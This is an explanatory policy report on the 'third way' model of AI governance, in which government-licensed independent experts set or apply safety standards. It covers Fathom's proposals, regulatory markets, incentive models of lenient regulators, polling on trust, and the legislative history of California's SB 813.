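# The "third way" model of AI governance: independent experts setting standards under government accountability

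## What the third-way model proposes

In the third-way model of AI governance, independent experts write or apply safety standards for AI developers and answer to a public authority that can overrule or dismiss them. Its advocates offer it as an alternative to direct regulation, where a government agency writes the rules and inspects the companies itself, and to self-regulation, where the companies write their own rules and inspect themselves. *Approach*, a statement of aims from Fathom, a US nonprofit that campaigns for the model, lists bills in California, Ohio and Virginia.

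Suppose a legislature decides that no AI model on the market may give an untrained person real help in making a dangerous pathogen. This is an outcome, a result the government demands without saying how to reach it. The legislators don't know how to measure "real help", so they leave the question to a licensed body of biologists and AI researchers. These experts write a standard, meaning a requirement or test method that says what a developer must do or show. Their standard has two groups of novices attempt the same laboratory tasks, one with the model and one without, and the model fails if it improves the results by more than a fixed margin. A developer then submits a model, and the body's staff run the test. This is an audit, an outsider's check of whether a company does what a law, a standard or its own published policy requires. If the experts let their tests become outdated or start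 favoring a developer, a state agency, called the overseer, takes away their license.

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes the same sequence as the invented case, except that several expert bodies hold licenses at once and developers do not have to apply to any of them. Fathom calls these bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. A developer that passes earns a seal of approval and, if the state chooses, some protection in lawsuits.

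### Where the phrase comes from

The name goes back to an open letter to California's lawmakers dated April 17, 2025. Its 21 signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Lawrence Lessig. The signers supported SB 813, a bill that would have the state's Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI models and would give developers of certified models legal protection. They wrote that under this "third-way" model, "independent experts will be able to devise strong safety standards" and would remain accountable to government leaders. Fathom's press release *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025), which published the letter four days later, called the bill "A Third-Way Approach" in its subheading.

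The letter's signers stressed that the system was entirely voluntary and acknowledged that they might disagree about what other policies the world needs. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* noted that the modest scope was winning over people who had opposed a wider bill the year before. The meaning of "independent" was also unsettled. The letter included industry leaders in the expert bodies, alongside academics and civil society, while Fathom's later outline makes the bodies fully independent of industry. Two business groups that opposed the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, complained that it shut industry out.

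Fathom, which published the letter, also sponsored the bill. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that brings it to a legislator and campaigns for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", or multistakeholder regulatory organization, the bill's term for the licensed bodies. Fathom had told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations could qualify, and that it was one of them. Fathom is funded by philanthropy and refuses corporate donations, including from AI labs, so its interest is not an ordinary commercial one. It still has a stake in the scheme's design, because it helped design the scheme and expects to hold one of the few licenses. The underlying idea predates the bill. In comments to a California working group, Fathom credited Hadfield and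 Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets" of licensed private regulators.

*AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a 2026 Just Security article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, uses "third way" for a different model. It calls for oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic labs and councils of users that are independent of both governments and companies and "answerable only to the public interest", with no market and no licenses. Its working example is the Oversight Board, which is funded only by Meta. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations do not. Unlike in the Californian model, no public authority stands above the experts, and nobody outside can dismiss them.

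### The argument

The case for the Californian version rests on three claims. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, make all three in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. The claims are about how institutions behave, so they can be tested against cases.

Proponents argue that governments lack technical expertise. The companies hold the relevant knowledge, much of it proprietary, and they develop new systems in weeks or months while regulators take years. This is a plausible description of most existing agencies. It is weaker as a claim about what a government could build, because a legislature can hire engineers and compel companies to open their records. A government institute that tests advanced AI models competently would be evidence against it. The argument also applies to the third-way model itself, since an agency that knows too little to regulate developers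 may know too little to judge the experts it licenses. The committee's staff reported this worry about the Attorney General's office. The agency would need some expertise to judge a testing plan, though presumably less than it would need to write one.

Companies have the knowledge but also what Hadfield and Freedman call a democratic deficit. Deciding which risks to accept is a choice about values, and nobody elected the people who now make it. A company that regulates itself also has a conflict of interest. The Just Security essay gives the example of Anthropic, an AI developer that in February 2026 dropped a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Hadfield and Freedman add that self-regulation can weaken support for binding law by looking like accountability.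 This is the least disputed of the three claims. The cases can show how far outside pressure makes up for the conflict of interest.

The remaining claim is that a licensed third party can close both gaps, with experts supplying the knowledge and the government providing legitimacy by setting outcomes, fixing who is liable for harm, and granting and withdrawing licenses. Hadfield and Freedman point to FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and to privately written fire codes that become binding when state fire marshals adopt them into law. They also cite ICANN, which manages internet names, as working under authority delegated by the US government, though the government gave up that role in 2016.

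This part of the proposal is the most open to doubt, because a third party could depend on industry for its data and income while having no more democratic standing than the companies do. The committee's staff warned that bodies competing for clients have a reason to lower their standards. Hadfield and Freedman also argue that only government can set a minimum standard that binds everyone and so protects careful developers from careless rivals, but in Fathom's version a careless developer does not have to apply. The proposed answer is that developers will take part because doing so gives them a better position in court, cheaper insurance, and access to buyers who insist on verification. Whether these incentives are strong enough is an empirical question.

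### What the polls measure

Advocates also appeal to public opinion. Americans, they say, trust neither government nor industry to govern AI but do trust independent experts.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% of adults have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% have as little confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Some of this distrust seems to depend on who holds office. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of 1,320 adults said that the government had done too little, so the distrust is not a wish for less regulation.

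The evidence of trust in experts comes largely from Fathom. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) puts trust in independent experts at 56%, compared with 50% for technology companies, 42% for federal agencies and 35% for elected officials in Washington. Its summary says that Americans trust experts "far more than government or industry", which overstates the six-point lead over industry. The survey's wording also helped the experts by describing them as "including those from groups representing the public interest". In early 2026 all four figures were higher, at 71%, 61%, 51% and 37% respectively, according to Fathom's *AI Governance*. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) gives the method.

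In both Fathom polls, respondents trusted the companies more than the federal agencies, which is awkward for a model that relies on a public agency to hold the experts accountable. The ranking depends on the question, though. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine its development, national regulatory agencies ranked in the top three and the companies ranked fourth.

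Gallup asked Americans separately who should test AI systems for safety and who should write the rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 72% want independent experts to run safety tests, against 48% for the government and 37% for each company. For writing the rules, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies acting together, and the published results give no figure for experts. So there is decent evidence that Americans want experts to check AI systems, but much less that they want experts to write the standards. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% favor compulsory independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% favor letting the federal government block a risky one. These measures are much stricter than a voluntary seal. When Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026),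 in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked whom people would trust to run advanced AI, the most common single answer was "none of the above", ahead of multinational and public-private partnerships.

| Poll | Sponsor or pollster | Sample | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Pew | 5,119 US adults, February 17–23, 2026 | Confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" |
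| Fathom, 2025 | Fathom | 2,036 interviews, August 28–September 4, 2025 | Trust in each group "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails" |
| Fathom, 2026 | Fathom, through Forbes Tate Partners | 2,036 people online, January 29–February 4, 2026 | Trust in each group to set guardrails |
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Nationally representative sample of US adults, 2025 | Who should write rules for AI companies; who should test systems before release |
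| Verasight | Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 18–19, 2026 | Support for or opposition to each of several regulations |
| Sargent and colleagues | RAND's American Life Panel | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | Whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI |

### What it takes to be accountable

The letter's signers promised experts who are accountable to government. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In the pathogen example, the expert body is the actor and the state agency is the forum. The developer, in turn, answers to the expert body.

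This definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for accountability. Publishing an annual report provides transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Giving consumer groups a seat on the board lets them participate before a decision is made, whereas accountability comes after it. The Just Security essay would have its experts answer to "the public interest", which is not a forum because it cannot question anybody.

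Bovens is fairly lenient about consequences. A sanction must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes it, and bad publicity can count as one. The forum does not have to impose the sanction itself. National audit offices, for example, can expose waste but usually cannot stop it, and they rely on parliaments to act on their findings. For a licensed expert body, the question is therefore whether the agency could realistically dismiss it. If Fathom is right that only a handful of organizations can do the work, an agency that dismisses one may have trouble replacing it, and both sides will know that.

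Accountability should prevent capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check. Capture can happen in any of the three jobs that the phrase "setting standards" tends to combine: writing the standard, checking developers against it, and enforcing it when a developer falls short. A captured writer makes the test easy, a captured checker passes models that should fail, and a captured enforcer does nothing about the failures. Some arrangements give all three jobs to one body and others split them up, so we ask the same six questions about each. The answers for Fathom's version follow.

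1. Who sets the goal? The government, after hearing from the public.
2. Who writes the standard? Each licensed expert body writes its own.
3. Who checks? The same body that wrote the standard.
4. Who pays? Fathom's outline names no payer. The committee's staff expected the expert bodies to earn revenue from certification and to compete for clients.
5. Who can punish? The expert body can withdraw a certificate, and with it any legal protection. A developer that never applied has no certificate to lose.
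6. Who can dismiss the expert body? The government, by revoking its license.

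## Regulatory markets: private regulators licensed by government

In Fathom's version, a careless developer can avoid oversight by never applying for it. The older proposal behind it would make oversight mandatory. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argued that governments should require AI companies to buy regulation from private suppliers, called private regulators, much as the law requires drivers to buy car insurance but lets them choose the insurer.

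Hadfield sketched the general idea in a 2017 book. She and Clark released the AI version in December 2019, when both had ties to OpenAI. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a law would regulate. Hadfield and Clark revised the text in 2023, and the current version is *Regulatory Markets* (2026).

### How the market would work

For self-driving cars, for example, the government begins by setting an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety.

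Private organizations, for-profit or nonprofit, then apply for licenses, and each must show that its way of regulating would achieve the outcome. One applicant might collect the data that the cars produce and use machine learning to spot driving that raises the risk of accidents. It could then order the carmaker to assess the risk, or change the car's software directly. Hadfield and Clark call such tools regulatory technology, and attracting investment in them is a main purpose of the scheme.

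Every carmaker must sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services. The contract, backed by government authorization, lets the regulator impose requirements and collect fines. A carmaker that finds its regulator slow or expensive can switch to another. The government tracks accidents involving cars made by each regulator's clients. If there are too many, it can attach conditions to the regulator's license, suspend it or revoke it.

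AI in hiring goes through the same steps, but the outcome is harder to define. A government might forbid hiring practices with an unjustifiable disparate impact, which disadvantage a protected group without good reason. Hadfield and Clark use discrimination to explain why they don't want to leave AI to ordinary technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization, a private body whose committees consist largely of industry experts, has published a document on bias in AI that sets out statistical measures. But societies decide whether a disparity is justified through legislatures and courts. In a regulatory market, elected governments would keep control of that decision by defining the outcome. This works better for accident rates than for hiring, because the word "unjustifiable" leaves most of the decision open. A private regulator that turns it into a test will make many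 of the value choices itself.

Governments already use outcome-based rules that let the regulated company choose the method. Regulatory markets would have an independent firm choose it instead, in order to attract private investment in oversight tools. Clark and Hadfield point out that Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $6 billion. They doubt that public agencies will ever invent good tools for overseeing AI, because the agencies' engineers lack the funds and the incentive. A private regulator with many clients could earn a return on a better test, and could sell it in every country that licensed the regulator. In the 2023 version of the proposal, Hadfield and Clark also imagine the government supervising 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

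Those numbers suit hiring or banking much better than the development of the most capable models. According to the same version, a competitive market of regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given type of AI. Each regulator needs several clients and has to fear losing them.

### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) keeps Hadfield and Clark's competing private bodies but makes participation voluntary. Ball wrote the paper as a fellow at Fathom and names their work as one of its largest inspirations. It covers only frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

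A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards, certifies developers that opt in and meet the standards, and audits them once a year. The commission audits and relicenses the bodies.

Developers join to gain protection from tort liability, the rules under which someone who suffers harm can sue for damages. If someone uses a certified model to defraud a thousand people, the victims can sue that person but not the developer. Developers lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection never covers a developer's own use of a model, for instance if a model under test escapes and defrauds people. California's SB 813 offered developers a version of this protection.

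Ball defends rewarding developers with protection from lawsuits by comparing AI with the telephone. People can't sue a phone company because a swindler made calls, and Ball argues that a technology with as many uses as AI should have similar protection. Otherwise, in Ball's view, judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, one lawsuit at a time. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Ball says, many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under Ball's proposal, AI developers would get the protection in exchange for accepting voluntary regulation.

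Ball objects to a single government regulator partly because companies can be expected to sway an agency that depends on them for information. Ball is at least as worried about pressure from others whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A single agency with power over frontier AI would give them all one place to lobby, perhaps for a rule that a licensed professional must review whatever the AI produces. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

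There are also practical reasons to use private regulators. Overseeing AI will probably require using AI, and agencies adopt new technology slowly. Congress also underfunds work that both parties support. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips with outdated computer systems and too little money. Companies may not want to share commercial secrets with an agency that could use them in an enforcement case.

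Ball concedes that governments can recruit able experts, as the British and American AI safety institutes did. But several of these objections also apply to Ball's own commission, which Congress could underfund and lobbyists could pressure. Ball's answer is to keep its powers narrow. The commission could issue and revoke licenses and conduct investigations, but it would have no broad power to make rules. That would give lobbyists less to win, but it wouldn't prevent Congress from underfunding the commission.

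Ball's main safeguard against lax private bodies is a collective penalty. If a badly supervised model causes major harm, the commission can revoke the license of the body responsible, and every developer it oversees loses its protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct. Ball also suggests making the bodies' staff sell their shares in AI companies, capping the proportion of staff from the industry, and keeping people who recently worked there off the bodies' boards.

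### The dynamic governance model

A month before the Californian letter, three researchers at Harvard used the phrase "third way" for a path between Europe's AI Act and China's controls. *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) describes a scheme in which the government picks a policy goal, and a partnership of government, industry and civil society writes standards for it. Independent auditors certify systems against these standards, while legislatures, agencies and courts decide who is liable for harm. Certified companies might get faster regulatory approval or temporary protection from liability.

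The article gives the example of a bank whose trading system teaches itself to move a price by placing orders and then cancelling them, which is illegal. An outside audit discovers this, and the partnership adds a test for it to the standards. The audit is compulsory in this example, though elsewhere in the article certification is voluntary.

The evidence behind the model comes from 49 interviews with technology executives, policymakers and congressional staff, and from an analysis of 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023–24. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the bills became law and only 17 got out of committee. The interviewees agreed that the existing arrangements were inadequate, but not on what should replace them. These findings are good evidence of a stalemate, but little evidence of whether certification would make AI safer. Nobody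 could have tested that, because the market for audits did not exist, and Carvão and colleagues expect it to take decades to mature.

In the Harvard researchers' model, industry helps write the standards, which Hadfield and Clark set out to avoid. To guard against capture, the Harvard researchers would rotate leadership and make officials wait before taking industry jobs. They want agencies to oversee the certifiers, but their article gives no procedure for dismissing a bad one.

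| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Carvão and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| What do they gain? | Permission to operate | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse | Faster approval, temporary liability protection |
| How many private bodies? | Several, in competition | Several, in competition | Several auditors, one set of standards |
| Who sets the goal? | Government | Legislature, as a heightened standard of care | Government |
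| Who writes the standard? | Each private regulator | Each private body | A public-private partnership |
| Who checks? | The same private regulator | The same private body | Independent auditors |
| Who pays? | The regulated companies | Private money, possibly philanthropic | Companies, with federal help to start the market |
| Who can punish? | The private regulator, by fines and orders | The private body, by ending protection | Courts and agencies |
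| Who can dismiss the private body? | Government, by revoking its license | A commission, and all the body's clients lose protection | Agencies oversee it; no dismissal procedure |

### Competing by leniency

California's committee staff objected to SB 813 on the grounds that bodies competing for clients will lower their standards, and the same objection applies to any market in regulation. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that fails to achieve the outcome the government sets loses its license. This is right if the government can measure the outcome and will act on what it finds, but otherwise regulators will cut quality. In their 2023 version, Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as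 failures of this kind. They hope that rival regulators will help by reporting each other's cheating.

Suppose a strict regulator would cost a carmaker $12 million a year in fees, safety work and delays, and a lenient one would cost $4 million. If the government never revokes a regulator's license, the carmaker saves $8 million a year by choosing the lenient one and has no reason to choose the strict one. The threat of revocation has to be strong enough to offset that saving.

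Now suppose that losing its regulator would cost the carmaker $40 million, because its cars must stay off the road until another regulator accepts it. A 10% yearly chance of revocation adds $4 million to the expected cost of the lenient regulator, for a total of $8 million, and the carmaker still prefers that regulator. A 30% chance adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million, which makes the strict regulator cheaper. The carmaker's preference switches at 20%, which is the saving from leniency divided by the loss from revocation.

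In a voluntary scheme like Ball's, the company can also stay out. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $10 million a year to a developer, and revocation would only take away that protection. The strict body still costs $12 million a year and the lenient one $4 million. With no risk of revocation, joining the lenient body leaves the developer $6 million better off. This gain shrinks as revocation becomes likelier, and beyond a 60% chance the developer does best to leave the scheme. It never moves to the strict body, because that would mean paying $12 million for something worth $10 million. So the threat of revocation can push developers toward strict bodies only if the protection is worth more than the strict body costs. Ball prefers a complete exemption from misuse suits, and accepts that some developers might not join for less.

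The collective penalty makes it riskier for developers to crowd into a lenient body. If each client has an independent 5% chance per year of causing a harm that leads to revocation, a lone client has a 5% chance per year of losing its protection, and each of six clients has about a 26% chance. But the penalty also becomes harder to use as a body gains clients. Revoking the license of a body with six leading developers would expose all of them to lawsuits, including the careful ones, so everyone involved might reasonably expect the commission not to do it.

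### A formal model of the incentives

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies the problem using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy peers who earn more. Its model has 50 private regulators, 50 AI companies, and a government that decides how to pay the regulators.

In the model, a regulator chooses to be strict or lax. Being strict costs it 1 unit of profit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax regulator catches none. The companies see this choice before deciding whether to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a strict regulator. They race each other for a prize. In the main illustration, a company that skips safety moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.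 With these numbers, companies choose to be unsafe if left alone, although society would be better off if they were safe.

Paying every regulator the same amount changes nothing, because the lax ones stay 1 unit ahead. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two conditional payments. A "bounty" goes to a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe behavior. With a payment of 1.2 units, their formulas give the regulators these profits:

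| How companies behave | Bounty, strict regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, strict regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a strict regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The outcome depends on the bottom row, where a strict regulator scares companies into behaving well. Under the bounty, that regulator then finds nothing to report and earns nothing, so regulators learn to be lax and companies end up as unsafe as they would be with no regulators. A larger bounty would make strictness profitable when companies are always unsafe, but it can't help in the bottom row because the strict regulator has no violations to report. Under the vigilant payment, the strict regulator earns 0.2 in that row and the lax one earns nothing, so more regulators become strict.

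In the model, the vigilant payment reduces unsafe behavior but doesn't end it. When all companies are safe, a lax regulator collects the payment without doing any work and earns 1.2, while a strict regulator earns 0.2. Regulators then grow complacent, and some companies go back to cutting corners.

The result applies to a real regulatory market only as far as the model's assumptions hold, and some of them are generous. The model assigns companies to regulators, so no company can shop for a lenient one. It represents the incentive to be lenient only by giving strict regulators lower profits, which Bova and colleagues justify partly by expecting companies to pay more for a favorable evaluation. They discuss regulatory capture but leave it out of the model. The decisive payment in the model comes from the government, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators are funded by their clients' fees.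 Evidence from pollution control and other fields suggests that who pays an auditor matters a good deal.

The most demanding assumption is that the government always discovers what a lax regulator missed. If it discovers only some of these failures, a strict regulator in the bottom row still earns the payment minus 1, but a lax one keeps the payment whenever the government fails to notice. The strict regulator earns more only if the payment multiplied by the government's chance of noticing is more than 1. At a payment of 1.2, the government has to notice more than 83% of the failures, and a government that can do that may not need private regulators to find unsafe AI. If it notices only 30%, the payment has to be above 3.3.

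Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a state regulator that detects unsafe behavior equally well. The state regulator reduces risk more, and deters every company in the cases where society wants safety. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market, because the state regulator also punishes companies when society would gain from faster, riskier development. Private regulators become less strict in those cases because strictness is unprofitable. But overregulation is no longer an important concern, they add, when AI can do enough harm to outsiders. The market therefore loses most of its advantage in the cases that people worry about most. The remaining argument for it is Hadfield and Clark's claim that private regulators would be better at detection, which this comparison doesn't test because it assumes equal detection.

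### Disasters too rare to count

A government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes because crashes are common, but engineered pandemics are too rare to judge a regulator of frontier AI the same way.

Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a bad regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the good regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 90% chance. An official who initially thought a regulator was equally likely to be good or bad should still put the chance that it is bad at 48% after ten clean years. The official has learned almost nothing from the record. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but the license was supposed to prevent one.

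Hadfield and Clark consider the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. In their example, the government sets a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group inside the licensing agency decides which companies qualify, based on whether their work "warrants high confidence" that the best available attacks would not get the model to help with bioterror toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence, review the license holders often at first, and add numerical measures as the science improves.

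This avoids waiting for a catastrophe, but the government's experts must then judge methods, as in a conventional approval system, instead of measuring an outcome. They have to understand attacks on AI models well enough to tell a good red team from a bad one. California's committee staff reported the same worry about the Attorney General's office. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments must build this expertise.

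Ball's proposal initially relies less on outcomes. The commission can revoke a body's license for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations, which it can discover from records before anyone gets hurt. Lawmakers could add targets later, such as a maximum number of incidents, once there is data on harm. Checking records should catch a body that breaks its own rules, but one that faithfully applies a useless test would be much harder to catch.

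Hadfield and Clark offer a more promising answer in their example of drones with facial recognition, where the government tests a private regulator by trying to break into the systems that regulator supervises. An agency could do something similar with frontier models by giving each regulator a model with a hidden dangerous flaw and recording how many find it. This would measure the detection rate, which Bova and colleagues consider a crucial sign of whether a regulatory market is healthy, and it would take weeks instead of decades. The test would only cover flaws the agency had thought to plant. Bova and colleagues also ask, but cannot answer, whether a government would discover a failing regulatory market early enough to change course.

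## California's SB 813: from certified safety to approved auditors

SB 813, the bill that the scholars' letter supported in April 2025, became law on September 9, 2026, with little of its original content left. The 2025 version would have had private experts certify AI models and given certified developers protection in court. Under the signed law, a state agency approves expert auditors, but developers don't have to hire them.

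The bill first dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects its successive texts. By late March 2025 the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, was using it for a scheme to certify AI.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Under the March 2025 text, a private body that wanted to become a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) would have to send the Attorney General a plan explaining how it would audit models, how it would deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and which updates to a model would require a new certificate. The Attorney General would assess the plan, the body's staff and its independence from the AI industry, but could not modify the plan. An approved MRO would certify models and applications, and withdraw the certificates of those that no longer met its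 requirements.

The MRO's designation would last three years and could be renewed. The Attorney General could revoke it earlier if the MRO had submitted a misleading plan, systematically departed from the plan, or lost its independence. The Attorney General could also revoke it if the MRO's methods had become obsolete or a model it had certified had caused significant harm.

In return, a certificate would give anyone sued over an injury or property damage an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves every part of it. The only exception would be for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the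 developer, because neither had intended the death.

The staff objected that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep looking for problems after a product goes on sale. A developer with a certificate would have little reason to do more than the certificate required. A business using the model would even have a reason not to look for dangers, in case its knowledge made a later accident look intentional. The staff compared the bill with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set a minimum level of care for developers, and the staff thought SB 813 would in effect set a maximum.

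A coalition of three advocacy groups, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down an airliner. They said the developer would escape liability even if the MRO had already begun withdrawing its certificate. The groups thought lawmakers should require AI developers to accept regulation, as they do with makers of other dangerous products. They also noted that the bill apparently required the Attorney General to approve at least one MRO, even if no applicant was good enough.

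The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that special legal protection for certified developers was unnecessary because courts already consider whether a defendant followed sensible safety standards. A certified developer could cite an MRO's standards in its defense if they were good, and injured people should not lose their rights because of bad ones. On this view, special protection makes the most difference when the standards are poor, which is a serious problem for the proposal. The argument doesn't entirely address Ball's position, since he wants protection partly because juries lack the expertise to judge AI safety. A developer that has followed a good standard still can't predict how a jury will judge it, and the certificate would have removed that uncertainty.

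McNerney agreed to weaken the reward, and the committee passed the bill by 10 votes to 0. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the amended bill would create a rebuttable presumption that a developer had exercised reasonable care if an MRO had certified its model at the time of the injury. The plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Businesses that used the model lost their protection altogether. The amendments also required the Attorney General to write minimum requirements for MROs' plans and rules on conflicts of interest.

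The supporters listed in 2025 were Fathom and 21 individuals. The opponents included business groups and consumer advocates. TechNet wanted California to use established standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, instead of creating new ones. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill left terms like "heightened care" and "significant harm" undefined. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill's voluntary approach, but warned lawmakers against creating premature expectations about what rules should exist and who should certify good faith.

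### A commission takes over

The bill did not leave the Senate Appropriations Committee until January 2026, by which time it had a different overseer and no longer included the presumption. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a new AI Standards and Safety Commission inside the Government Operations Agency would designate the private bodies, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). They would still set their own requirements, certify models and withdraw certificates. The commission would compare their standards, keep a public registry of them and advise state agencies that buy or regulate AI.

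Fathom continued to support the bill. It compared IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, and to LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. TechNet objected that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The objection was fair, because the scheme was voluntary and had just lost its main reward. The Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested in 2025, however, that a certificate might be attractive enough without legal protection, because customers and government buyers would trust it.

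The consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers were still listed as opponents in January, along with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The list may have been out of date, since the same document still included an estimate of what the abandoned presumption would cost the courts. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on January 27, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).

In June the bill changed again, to have the commission itself write the standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes two tiers. A minimum compliance standard would set out how to tell whether an AI system met the requirements of California law, and an advanced safety standard would set out how to tell whether it substantially exceeded them. Auditors would apply the standards, and IVOs, which the committee's staff called "super-auditors",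 would be qualified to use the advanced tier. Outside experts could submit advanced standards, but the commission would evaluate them.

In the pathogen example, this would have moved test design from the licensed biologists to a state commission. Its seven members would have been two people from AI businesses, an AI safety academic, one representative each for civil society and workers, an accountant, and the Attorney General or a delegate. In the July version, the governor would have appointed four of them and the legislature two. Encode, an AI advocacy group, had asked for the legislature to appoint some of the members.

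Fathom had been the only organization on the earlier lists of supporters, but by July this version had ten. The Alliance for Secure AI liked having a standing commission write the standards and independent auditors apply them. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, had recommended a central AI council in 2024. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter from the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network, endorsed both SB 813 and a companion bill on auditors. The consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers were no longer listed as opponents.

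The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still opposed the bill, though the Chamber was willing to drop its opposition if the bill changed. It argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists. The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would go through California's usual rulemaking process, with public comment and court review. Otherwise, it argued, they might work like regulations without those safeguards. TechNet worried about conflicting state schemes, since Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut was considering a pilot program.

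OpenAI, Anthropic and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, did not appear on any of the lists of supporters and opponents that legislative staff compiled in April 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The two developers' absence is weak evidence of what they thought of independent checks, since both publicly supported an Illinois bill that required large developers to hire outside auditors every year. The Assembly committee's staff noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties.

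### What the signed law requires

On August 13 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with an amendment that let it take effect even if its companion bill failed (*Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026*, 2026). Amendments later that month removed the commission and both tiers of standards. They eliminated both what the Chamber had complained about, seven people setting standards for everything, and what the Alliance for Secure AI had praised. The Senate approved the amended bill 37 to 0 on August 30.

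The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how to approve and dismiss IVOs, but sets no deadline for approving the first one.

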